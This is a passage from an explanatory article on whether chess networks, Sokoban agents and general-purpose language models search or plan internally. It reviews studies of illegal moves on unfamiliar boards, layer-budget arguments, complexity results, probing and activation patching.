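3. No outside program searches on its behalf.
4. No method that judges only the present position could play at that level.
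5. Therefore the network searches internally.

The first step holds for the chess networks and, to a lesser extent, for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, although their level of play depends a good deal on their opponents.

The second step is also sound, but it rules out only a lookup table. In the work by Ruoss and colleagues, just 1.33% of the puzzle positions were also in the training set. (For ordinary test positions the figure was 14.7%, mostly from the first few moves of the game.) A new position can still contain familiar features, such as a pawn structure, an attack on the king or a weak square. A network that has learned what those features are usually worth can judge the position without having stored it and without searching.

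The third step holds for the chess networks, except when they use Stockfish in won positions. With a commercial model, a researcher has to trust the company or the interface settings on this point.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Results such as the 2895 rating seem to refute that step, since the network reached that level without a search program. Leela's network also plays strongly without MCTS. But a defender can reply that these networks search internally, so their strong play still relies on search. We can't resolve this disagreement from the ratings alone, because using them to show that a network searches assumes the fourth step, and using them to refute that step assumes that the networks don't search.

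Comparing the networks' sizes gives a hint that doesn't rely on either assumption. The 9 million and 136 million parameter networks both have eight layers, but the larger one is wider and 234 Elo points stronger. The 270 million parameter network is as wide as the 136 million parameter one but has twice as many layers, which added only 40 points.

A search that follows a line move by move needs later layers to build on earlier ones, so if strength came mainly from looking further ahead, depth should have helped more than width. In a separate test with total parameters held fixed, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. This is consistent with the networks mostly storing more and better patterns, but the evidence is weak because a wider network could also consider more branches in parallel, and eight layers might be enough for a short search.

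The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is stronger evidence against the argument as applied to language models. The smallest chess network, with eight layers and 9 million parameters, did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on puzzles and had a higher rating against bots. Playing at GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's level therefore does not require more computation than a very small network can do in one pass per legal move.

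Weak play also does not show that a model isn't searching, because a program that searches two plies ahead with a poor evaluation function will play badly. To distinguish search from learned heuristics, researchers need positions where learned patterns stop helping but the rules still apply.

### Familiar, altered and random positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built such a test for general-purpose models. They can't see what is in the training data of commercial models, so they used a database of master games to estimate how familiar a position is likely to be. They made three groups of 500 positions:

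- *Well known.* Opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- *Near the training data.* Positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start of the game, leaving out any that the database contains.
- *Randomly assembled.* Both kings and up to ten other pieces per side, placed on random squares.

Each model received the position in FEN, the standard text notation for a chess position. It had to reply with its move in two notations, followed by a justification of at most three sentences. Because the move came first, a model that didn't reason before answering had to choose it without any written analysis.

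To score the moves, Pleiss and colleagues used centipawn loss, the amount by which a move worsens the player's position according to Stockfish:

$$\ell=\min\big(\max(0,\;e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{after}}),\;1000\big)$$

$e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are Stockfish's evaluations before and after the move, from the moving player's perspective. The best move has a loss of 0, a loss above about 100 is a blunder, and an illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

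The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in September and October 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. GPT-5 ran at both minimal and moderate reasoning settings, while Gemini and Claude ran only at their lowest.

| Model | Legal moves: known / near / random | Average loss: known / near / random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% / 17.6% / 4.2% | 648 / 893 / 989 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% / 72.0% / 32.4% | 175 / 514 / 849 |
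| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% / 79.0% / 35.0% | 56 / 441 / 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% / 100% / 87.6% | 9 / 70 / 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 99.8% / 91.8% / 48.4% | 14 / 207 / 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 97.8% / 83.0% / 28.0% | 35 / 434 / 830 |

(The GPT rows use the move each model gave in coordinate notation and the other two rows use standard notation, with slightly different Stockfish settings. Small differences between companies therefore mean little.)

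Every model did worse on the second group than on the first, and worse still on the third. Pleiss and colleagues also compared the GPT models with a player that picks legal moves at random. With illegal moves counted at 1,000, the GPT models with no reasoning or minimal reasoning did worse than the random player in every group, except for GPT-5 in the well-known positions.

When Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves, GPT-5 lost an average of 26 centipawns in the well-known positions, about a quarter of the random player's loss. On the randomly assembled boards, none of these models did better than random.

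Moving GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning cut its average loss by 77% in the well-known positions, 85% in the near group and 65% in the random group. With moderate reasoning, it made no illegal moves in the first two groups, and its share of legal moves in the random group rose from about a third to almost nine in ten. It used more tokens on less familiar positions, averaging about 3,400 per well-known position, 11,800 per near position and 17,000 per random one.

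One random position shows that anticipating the opponent's reply remained difficult. White is in check and should move the king away, after which a pawn will promote. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn at once, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried a knight capture. Both moves are illegal because they leave the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 noticed the check and found a legal capture, but it missed Black's best reply, a queen check that stops the pawn and wins the game for Black.

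### What the fall in performance shows about search

The update rule $T$, which turns a position and a move into the next position, is the same on a random board as in a famous opening. A program that searches with an exact version of $T$ may misjudge a strange position, but it won't make illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues therefore treat the illegal moves as their most robust evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns and have not learned the rules in a general form. They are more cautious about move quality, because people might also choose worse moves on such boards and the study did not test people.

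Their comparison with Leela Chess Zero supports that caution. Using MCTS with a limit of two seconds per position, Leela had an average loss of about 4 in its best group and 54 in its worst, a ratio of about 14. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the ratio between the random and well-known groups was about 16. Leela certainly searches, yet its loss was also several times higher on some groups than on others, so a steep rise in loss doesn't by itself show that a model isn't searching. Leela's absolute losses were far smaller. It also made no illegal moves, but this isn't evidence that it learned the rules, because ordinary code supplies its legal moves.

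Pleiss and colleagues placed the pieces at random, so the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, against 0.4% of the well-known ones. A player in check must get out of it, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. Positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves in the random group. In random positions without a check, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves only 0.9% of the time.

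The models' poor handling of check explains a good part of the main result, but not all of it. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's share of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in the near group to 51.7% in the random group, and every other model's share rose too. Checks may also distort the comparison with random play. A player in check often has only a few legal moves, so a random choice has a fair chance of being the best one. The random player's average includes all of these positions, while the models' averages for legal moves leave out the many in which they played an illegal move.

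More basically, some illegal moves may come from misreading the board rather than misapplying the rules. FEN represents runs of empty squares as digits, and a language model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split an unusual line of FEN in ways that are rare in the model's training data. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test other ways of presenting the board. Separate questions about the pieces on the board, like those in *ChessQA*, would help distinguish misreadings from rule errors.

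The low reasoning settings also limit the conclusion. The comparison of GPT-5 with Gemini and Claude shows how these models choose a move within a few forward passes, when they answer almost at once, but gives little evidence of how well they can search in writing. In addition, 200 of Claude's 500 answers on random boards began with free-form analysis, against the instructions, and were cut off at a limit of 1,024 tokens. Excluding those answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves on these boards from 72.0% to 54.3%.

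Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memory, chiefly because the loss fell by 22.5% per thousand tokens in well-known positions but only 3.8% in random ones. These figures are the total improvement divided by the total number of tokens, so they don't show what an extra thousand tokens would add. An engine would show a similar pattern, since it may confirm a standard opening move almost at once but needs to search far more when the position is complicated. The large rise in legal moves on random boards fits the idea that the model uses its written text to check the rules at least as well as it fits their conclusion.

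The results suggest at least that, with little or no reasoning, these models could not reliably read an unfamiliar board and generate legal moves from it, which they would need to do to search it reliably. The same models play well on familiar boards, but the test doesn't show whether they do so by search or by learned heuristics.

### A chess network on strange boards

A network trained only on chess can be used to check whether learned systems inevitably make illegal moves on strange boards. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used behavioural cloning to train a 270 million parameter transformer on the Stockfish data released by Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes to another piece, such as boards with three white queens. They then tested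 the network on boards of this kind and on others that could not have appeared in its training data.

The study tested compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in ways that training did not include. A network that has learned the rule for how a queen moves, rather than only how queens move in typical games, should be able to handle a board with three queens. The network was free to choose illegal moves, so the share of its moves that were legal measures how well it had learned the rules.

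| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other boards with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network rarely played illegal moves. All four illegal moves in the second row involved a pinned piece, one that may not move because it shields its own king. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, so the network usually respected this rule. Its mistakes resemble the language models' trouble with checks, since avoiding either requires seeing whether a move would leave the king under attack.

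Move quality is harder to judge from these figures. Agreement with Stockfish is bound to be lower for starting positions than for puzzles, because a starting position has many good moves and a puzzle has only one. But on the knight-filled boards, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. A random choice on a board with 60 legal moves would be in the top ten about 17% of the time, so the network still followed most of the rules but no longer chose good moves.

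Mészáros and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having the network play whole games of normal chess and Chess960 against weakened settings of Stockfish. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order and play then continues almost as in normal chess. The network finished 115 Elo points above Stockfish's level 2 in normal chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960. The Chess960 games began from positions that Stockfish had already played forward for ten moves, so a lack of memorised openings can't fully explain the drop.

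The network's ratings against opponents on Lichess were almost the same in the two versions, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, while people also rely on familiar patterns and openings and so, like the network, play worse in Chess960. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the researchers couldn't control who played the network online. If it is right, the network behaves more like a player who relies on patterns than like an engine that searches.

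The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Nearly 96% of its moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. An engine can switch to a new goal by changing how it scores the end of the game. This network had no input indicating that the goal had changed, so Horde tests how far its learned patterns carry over. A network that searched for checkmate would have struggled too.

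These results weaken the argument that the language models failed because transformers cannot learn general rules. A transformer can learn rules that hold on boards far outside its training data, at least when it is trained on hundreds of millions of positions and receives each square as a separate token. The language models had neither advantage. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of model on the same set of random boards, so it is unclear which advantage matters more.

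### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

Tic-tac-toe makes the contrast between search and patterns easier to see because its whole game tree is small enough to solve. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small general-purpose language models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. Each model wrote some reasoning and then a move, and was rewarded for using the right format, playing legally and matching a best move according to minimax. This is another case of amortisation, because the model learns to match answers supplied by a complete search.

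The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved most, from finding a best move in 8.0% of positions before this training to 75.6% at its best afterwards. Its accuracy was about the same on positions it had and had not trained on, so it was not simply recalling answers.

When Nagar and Tan drew the board in ASCII characters instead of describing it in words, accuracy fell from 73% to 44% in their main text. In their full table, which uses the best version of the model for each format, it fell from 75.6% to 50.3%. The position and the rules were the same in both formats. A version of the model trained only to play legal moves also did worse, playing legal moves 100% of the time with a description but 65.6% with a drawing. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from difficulty reading the board, which also complicates the results on random chess positions.

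Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the game, so when a position has only one best move, a complete minimax search would choose the corresponding square on both boards every time. Across all pairs of boards, the trained model chose corresponding moves 56.7% of the time for board families it had trained on and 57.7% for families it had not seen. Disagreement is harmless when a position has several equally good moves, but when Nagar and Tan limited the comparison to pairs with a single best move, agreement rose only to 60.0% and 62.7%.

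Positions near the end of the game give even stronger evidence against search. With at most two squares left, there are at most two ways to finish the game, so even a very shallow working search would always find a best move unless the model misread the board. The model found one in 83.1% of these positions, while a random legal move would have been right 76.0% of the time.

Nagar and Tan also trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 1.000 at identifying whose turn it was and whether the game was in its early, middle or late stage. For the strategic situation, meaning whether the player had a guaranteed win or had to block a threat, they scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it. Both scores are well above guessing, so the model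 has some strategic information, but reinforcement learning did not add to it. A more flexible probe scored about 0.75 and also showed no improvement from reinforcement learning.

A model that had worked out the game tree before writing should represent the strategic situation clearly, since the tree would show which side was winning. The low scores suggest the model hadn't done this. They don't rule out that it works something out later, in its written reasoning, because the probes used only activations from before the writing began.

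Nagar and Tan used activation patching to find where in the model the move is determined. They paired boards that differed in the placement of one piece and had different best moves. They then copied activations from one board's run into the other's at the point where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the answer to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The information that determines the answer is therefore in place late in the network, but the experiment does not show whether it came from comparing branches or from a learned rule.

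The model sometimes writes what looks like a plan. In one example, it plays O and explains that taking a certain square will force X to block in the centre, after which O will win. Nagar and Tan note that the move is optimal even though the model misdescribes the board. X already holds the centre and has two ways to win on the next turn. Only two squares are empty, and O loses whichever it takes, so any legal move would have counted as optimal. The explanation has the form of look-ahead, with a move, a reply and a result, but neither the reply nor the result was possible.

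## How much look-ahead fits into one forward pass

The computation a search needs depends on how many positions it examines and how many steps it must take in order. Each layer of a network works on many numbers at once, so a forward pass can do many calculations in parallel. But a step that needs another step's result has to wait for a later layer, so the fixed number of layers limits how many steps can be done in order.

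### The layer budget

A typical middlegame position in chess has about 35 legal moves. With 35 replies to each move and 35 answers to each reply, three plies give

$$35\times 35\times 35=42{,}875$$

lines of play. Leela's network has 15 layers and holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, according to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. That makes 49,152 numbers at any one layer, or about one for each line. Walker and Lyons needed 75 labels to describe a single chess position, so the full tree does not fit. Go is far worse. Its 19×19 board starts with 361 legal moves, and three plies give about 47 million lines.

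In the best case, alpha-beta pruning would cut the 42,875 chess lines to 1,259. But it can skip a branch only after finishing an earlier one, so it evaluates fewer positions but needs more sequential steps, and a forward pass has few sequential steps.

Looking deeper along a few lines costs much less. Suppose a network needs $g$ layers to work out positions one ply further on, $b$ layers to pass values back one ply, and $e$ layers to evaluate the final positions. Looking $d$ plies ahead then fits into $L$ layers if

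$$d(g+b)+e\le L$$

With $g=2$, $b=1$ and $e=3$, a 15-layer network could look four plies ahead. These values are invented, and a real network also needs layers to read the board and produce the move. Still, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the depth, while the number of lines multiplies at every ply. A network that considered three candidate moves, two replies to each and two answers to each reply would have only 12 lines to store. Learned patterns could supply the candidates, as the policy network does in AlphaZero.

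### Why MCTS does not fit

MCTS is a poor match for a forward pass because each simulation depends on the ones before it. In the earlier example with a knight move and a pawn move, the program could return to the knight move only after a bad result had lowered the pawn move's score.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. If each simulation took a single layer, a network would need 800 layers to run them in sequence in one forward pass. Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model from Alibaba, has 64. A simulation would also need far more than one layer. When Leela runs as an engine, each simulation's evaluation uses all 15 of the network's layers, so 800 evaluations in sequence would take 12,000 layers.

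One objection is that the simulations need not run one at a time. Engines often start many together and temporarily lower the score of any branch that a simulation is already exploring, so that the others explore different branches. With batches of 100, it would take eight rounds to run 800 simulations. If each round took five layers, all eight would take 40 layers, which fits within 64.

But the network would then need 100 parallel evaluators, each fitting into a fraction of those five layers, and a place to store the visit counts. It would also need a separate copy of all of this for each round. The layer count doesn't strictly rule out such a design, but it is hard to see why training would produce it when the same layers could learn to judge the position better.

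The argument thus rules out ordinary MCTS, which runs simulations one after another, by a wide margin. It doesn't rule out an amortised network that usually gives the same answer as MCTS, or shallow look-ahead in parallel. A network could follow a few candidate moves for two or three plies at the same time and compare the results at the end. Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in Leela's network. A language model that writes before it answers also has more than one forward pass in which to compute.

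### Results from complexity theory

One result in complexity theory relates transformers to TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. A threshold circuit consists of simple gates that each output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates stays the same length however large the input becomes. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.

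A transformer has a similar shape, since a longer input adds parallel work but no layers. *Saturated Transformers Are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2022) proved that one idealised kind of transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal later extended the result to transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

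Standard chess has a fixed size, so theorists study versions on n×n boards with more pieces. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win in this kind of chess is EXPTIME-complete, and Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. (The chess proof leaves out the fifty-move rule, and the Go proof uses the simplest rule against repetition.) EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest ones solvable in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. An ordinary computer can simulate a fixed transformer in polynomial time, so no single transformer can play perfectly on boards of every size in one pass.

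This conclusion is sound, but it has little bearing on standard boards. TC⁰ and EXPTIME describe how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, and a standard chess board is fixed at 8×8. Chess has a finite number of positions, so in principle a shallow circuit could look up the best move in an enormous table. The table would be too large to build, but the theorems don't address that practical limit.

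The theorems also concern perfect play in the hardest positions, whereas a strong player needs only good moves in the positions that come up in games. They don't separate networks from engines, because neither a transformer nor Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move can solve n×n chess. Researchers have to study trained networks to learn how much look-ahead fits into a real network's layers.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

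Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a search-like algorithm in a very small transformer, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, that they had trained to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt listed the tree's edges in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model had to output the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees not seen in training.

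The first step is the hard one, because at a fork the model must pick the branch that leads to the goal before it writes anything. It does this by working backwards from the goal, which requires no choices because every node except the root has exactly one parent.

One example tree contains the path 1 → 2 → 4 → 7 → 9, with node 9 as the goal. In the first layer, an attention head links the two ends of each edge, so the token for 9 also records that its parent is 7. The model also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where it makes its prediction. The head in layer 2 then looks up the parent of 9 and writes 7, layer 3 writes 4, layer 4 writes 2, and layer 5 writes 1. Node 1 is the root, so the correct first step is 2.

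To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the height the head was supposed to look up. If the account was right, the swap should not hurt the model's performance, and for paths of up to five edges the model kept almost all of it.

This method can follow paths of at most five edges, because the model uses one of its six layers to join the edges. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at token positions it doesn't otherwise need. The last layers join these partial paths to the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of those positions, predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five edges but changed much more for longer ones.

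As a fallback, the model also raises the probability of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a dead end can't lead to a distant goal. The small network uses this heuristic together with the exact method.

The result shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a chain of dependent steps in one pass, at about one step per layer. However, the task is much easier than chess or Go. The prompt contains the whole tree, while a chess network must work out each new position by applying the rules. The goal is also known in advance, and the path upwards never requires a choice, so the model has no branches to compare and no opponent to allow for.

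A model can write out a chain of steps as text instead of computing it across its layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task with one-layer transformers, which write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

### What happens as graphs grow

A transformer can look ahead more than one step per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs, in which edges have a direction and a node can have several parents. The model received a list of edges, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

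They measured the difficulty of each puzzle by how far a solver must look to tell the right path from the wrong ones:

$$\text{lookahead}=\min\{|P|,\ \max_i|S_i|\}$$

$|P|$ is the length of the path to the goal, and the $|S_i|$ are the lengths of the other paths from the start. If the goal is five steps away but every wrong path ends within two steps, the lookahead is two, because following the wrong paths that far is enough to eliminate them.

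In the trained models, each node's activations stored a set of other nodes reachable from it. Each layer could merge this set with the set stored for a node at its edge. For example, if node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, one merge adds node 5 to node 1's set. In the ideal case the sets double in size at every layer, so six layers could cover a chain of 64 nodes. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have, and one trained on lookaheads of up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but no further.

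Doubling carries over only partly to games, where it would otherwise let a network look much further ahead with the same number of layers. Two consecutive stretches of a path through a graph can always be joined, but in chess the opponent chooses moves in the middle of a line. A network could therefore safely join two stretches only where the opponent's replies are forced or the network can predict them.

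The training examples determined whether the models learned to search. Searching a randomly generated graph rarely requires a lookahead above 2, and a model trained on such graphs did badly on those that required more. Saparov and colleagues got near-perfect results only when they spread the lookaheads evenly and removed clues that would let the model guess. Records of chess games are not balanced or filtered this way. Familiar patterns probably predict most of the moves in them, and if so, training on them does little to make a network learn deep search.

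Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size. Even with the best training examples, the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't learn it more reliably. Having the models write out the search step by step reduced the number of layers needed, but they still struggled with larger graphs.

All of these were small models trained from scratch, and Saparov and colleagues accept that far larger models or other training methods might succeed. The models that did learn the task show that transformers can carry out the algorithm, so the result is about whether models learn it in training.

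The kind of graph matters too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests that this is because a network can give each point of a grid something like coordinates and use them to tell whether a path exists. A network that does this gets the right answer without following any path.

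### Plans inside Sokoban networks

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a one-player puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a type of recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, for nine layers of computation in sequence. It also carries its internal state over to the next move, so it can keep improving a plan as it plays. The network learned from rewards alone, without a search program or an explicit model of what its moves would do.

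Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets. Probes trained on the board alone did far worse.

The routes grew over successive steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grew at once. Some also changed, as in one level where the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one.

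To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. In levels with a short route and a long route, they added vectors to the agent's activations that erased the short route from the plan and began the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials when walking and 80.6% when pushing a box. With vectors from untrained probes, those rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

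Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of a similar network. Its state includes grids with one number per square, and many of these grids each stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right.

Small sets of weights, the same for every square, extend a route by one square at a time. They usually extend it straight ahead, and a weaker set extends it around corners. These weights encode where a push takes a box, so they contain part of the update rule $T$.

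Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights that extend a route carry these activations back along it, erasing the last few steps and letting another route take over. When two routes lead a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

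More computing time improves the plans. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more runs through its layers, and its plans increasingly matched its later moves. The earlier *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that six such steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, mostly by preventing hasty early pushes. The benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

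The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that most of them give the network extra time to compute its plan.

The two papers by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on whether this amounts to search. In the earlier one, a probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, but they found no sign that the network gave whole plans a value and compared them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. In the later paper, they found competing routes and a signal that travels backwards from bad outcomes, which come close to meeting the second and third criteria for search.

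The match is only partial, because the signal doesn't measure how good a plan is, as an engine's evaluation does. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to its target sooner. There is also no opponent, so the network never has to account for the worst reply.

These networks use the same weights in every run through their layers, so unlike transformers, they don't need a separate copy of the extension step for each run. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feed-forward network, which doesn't repeat its layers, so repetition may help without being essential.

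Sokoban also shows why the complexity results settle so little. It is PSPACE-complete when the board can grow without limit, so fixed-depth transformers can't solve it in general either, but a network with 1.29 million parameters solves many small levels.

### Planning ahead in general-purpose language models

In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a case of look-ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's general-purpose models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they broke the model's activations into features and traced how these influenced one another while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

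At the end of the first line, features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the features for the last word influenced the words before it, which meets the definition of look-ahead. The experiment doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each rhyme and compared them.

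In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (ICML 2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues found a much shorter horizon in written reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the test tasks. At each point in the text, they tried to predict the final answer from the model's activations.

One of the 12 tasks was to say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list is in the prompt, so a model could in principle work out the answer before it starts writing. But after the smaller model had counted every digit except the last, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94.

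A probe can miss information that the model stores in another form or spreads over several tokens. But the models also did little better than chance on this task when they had to answer without reasoning, which supports the probe's result. They had not learned to tell odd from even in one forward pass, although in theory a threshold circuit of constant depth can do it.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe found signs of the answer at the start of the reasoning. These signs were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough first impression rather than the result of a finished plan.

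The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of foresight. A model can reach "rabbit" by association from "grab it" and "carrot", then write towards that word. The odd-or-even answer depends on every digit in the list, so a model can't reach it by association.

Neither study used chess, but a chess position can resemble either case. A common checkmate pattern is like the rhyme because a network could recognise where the pieces are heading and choose a first move that fits. In a long exchange of captures on an unfamiliar board, the final position depends on every move, so a network that can't apply those moves within its layers has to guess the result or write the moves down.

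## Evidence of look-ahead inside chess networks

To find out whether Leela Chess Zero's network itself looks ahead, researchers switch off the engine's Monte Carlo tree search and study the policy network alone. The network is a specialised transformer with one token per square, not a language model.

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million parameters. It learned to match the results of tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so it is an amortised player, like the networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations. A Lichess account that uses only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600.

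The network gets some help with the rules. The input for each square marks which other squares a piece could reach from there in one move, and ordinary code removes illegal moves from the output. Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current one, because altering a board is much easier than inventing a history that leads to the altered board.

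### Choosing puzzles that need calculation

One of their puzzles shows what they were looking for. Black's king is on h8, in the corner, and White has a rook on d4 and a knight that can reach g6. White wins in three plies:

1. The knight goes to g6 and gives check.
2. Black's h-pawn captures the knight, which is the only legal reply, and this opens the h-file.
3. The rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

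Judged by material alone, the first move just loses a knight. It makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions have at least three plies. To remove the easy ones, they dropped every puzzle where a tiny chess network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. They also required the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

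The results therefore describe a narrow and unusual group of positions. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent replies by moving to the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects Jenner and colleagues found were generally much weaker in puzzles without this feature.

### Patching the square of a future move

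Jenner and colleagues made one small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece to a different square, to get the paired boards that patching needs. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the tiny network. In the example, the change was on h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the black king. They then patched in activations from the altered board, one square in one layer at a time.

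They measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the winning move, where a move with probability $p$ has log odds of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A fall of 1.88 takes a probability from 50% to 13%.

In the early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two inputs differed only there. In the last layers, patching g6, the knight's destination, did the most damage, which is also expected because Leela computes a move's score from the activations at its starting and landing squares.

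In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook gives mate on the third ply, though no piece moves there on the first. The same held across the dataset, where patching the third-ply destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first- and third-ply destinations. Patching it lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a probability falling from 50% to 37%.

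Patching the destination square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even when it differed from the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for patching to matter. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make White's first move look worse. Either explanation could be right, but minimax depends on the opponent's reply, so the patching results lack evidence for this part of a search.

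### Attention heads that connect the plies

If the network uses what it stores at h4 to choose a move to g6, something must carry the information from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues patched each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn, and one had a much larger average effect than any other. They call it L12H12, for head 12 in layer 12. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

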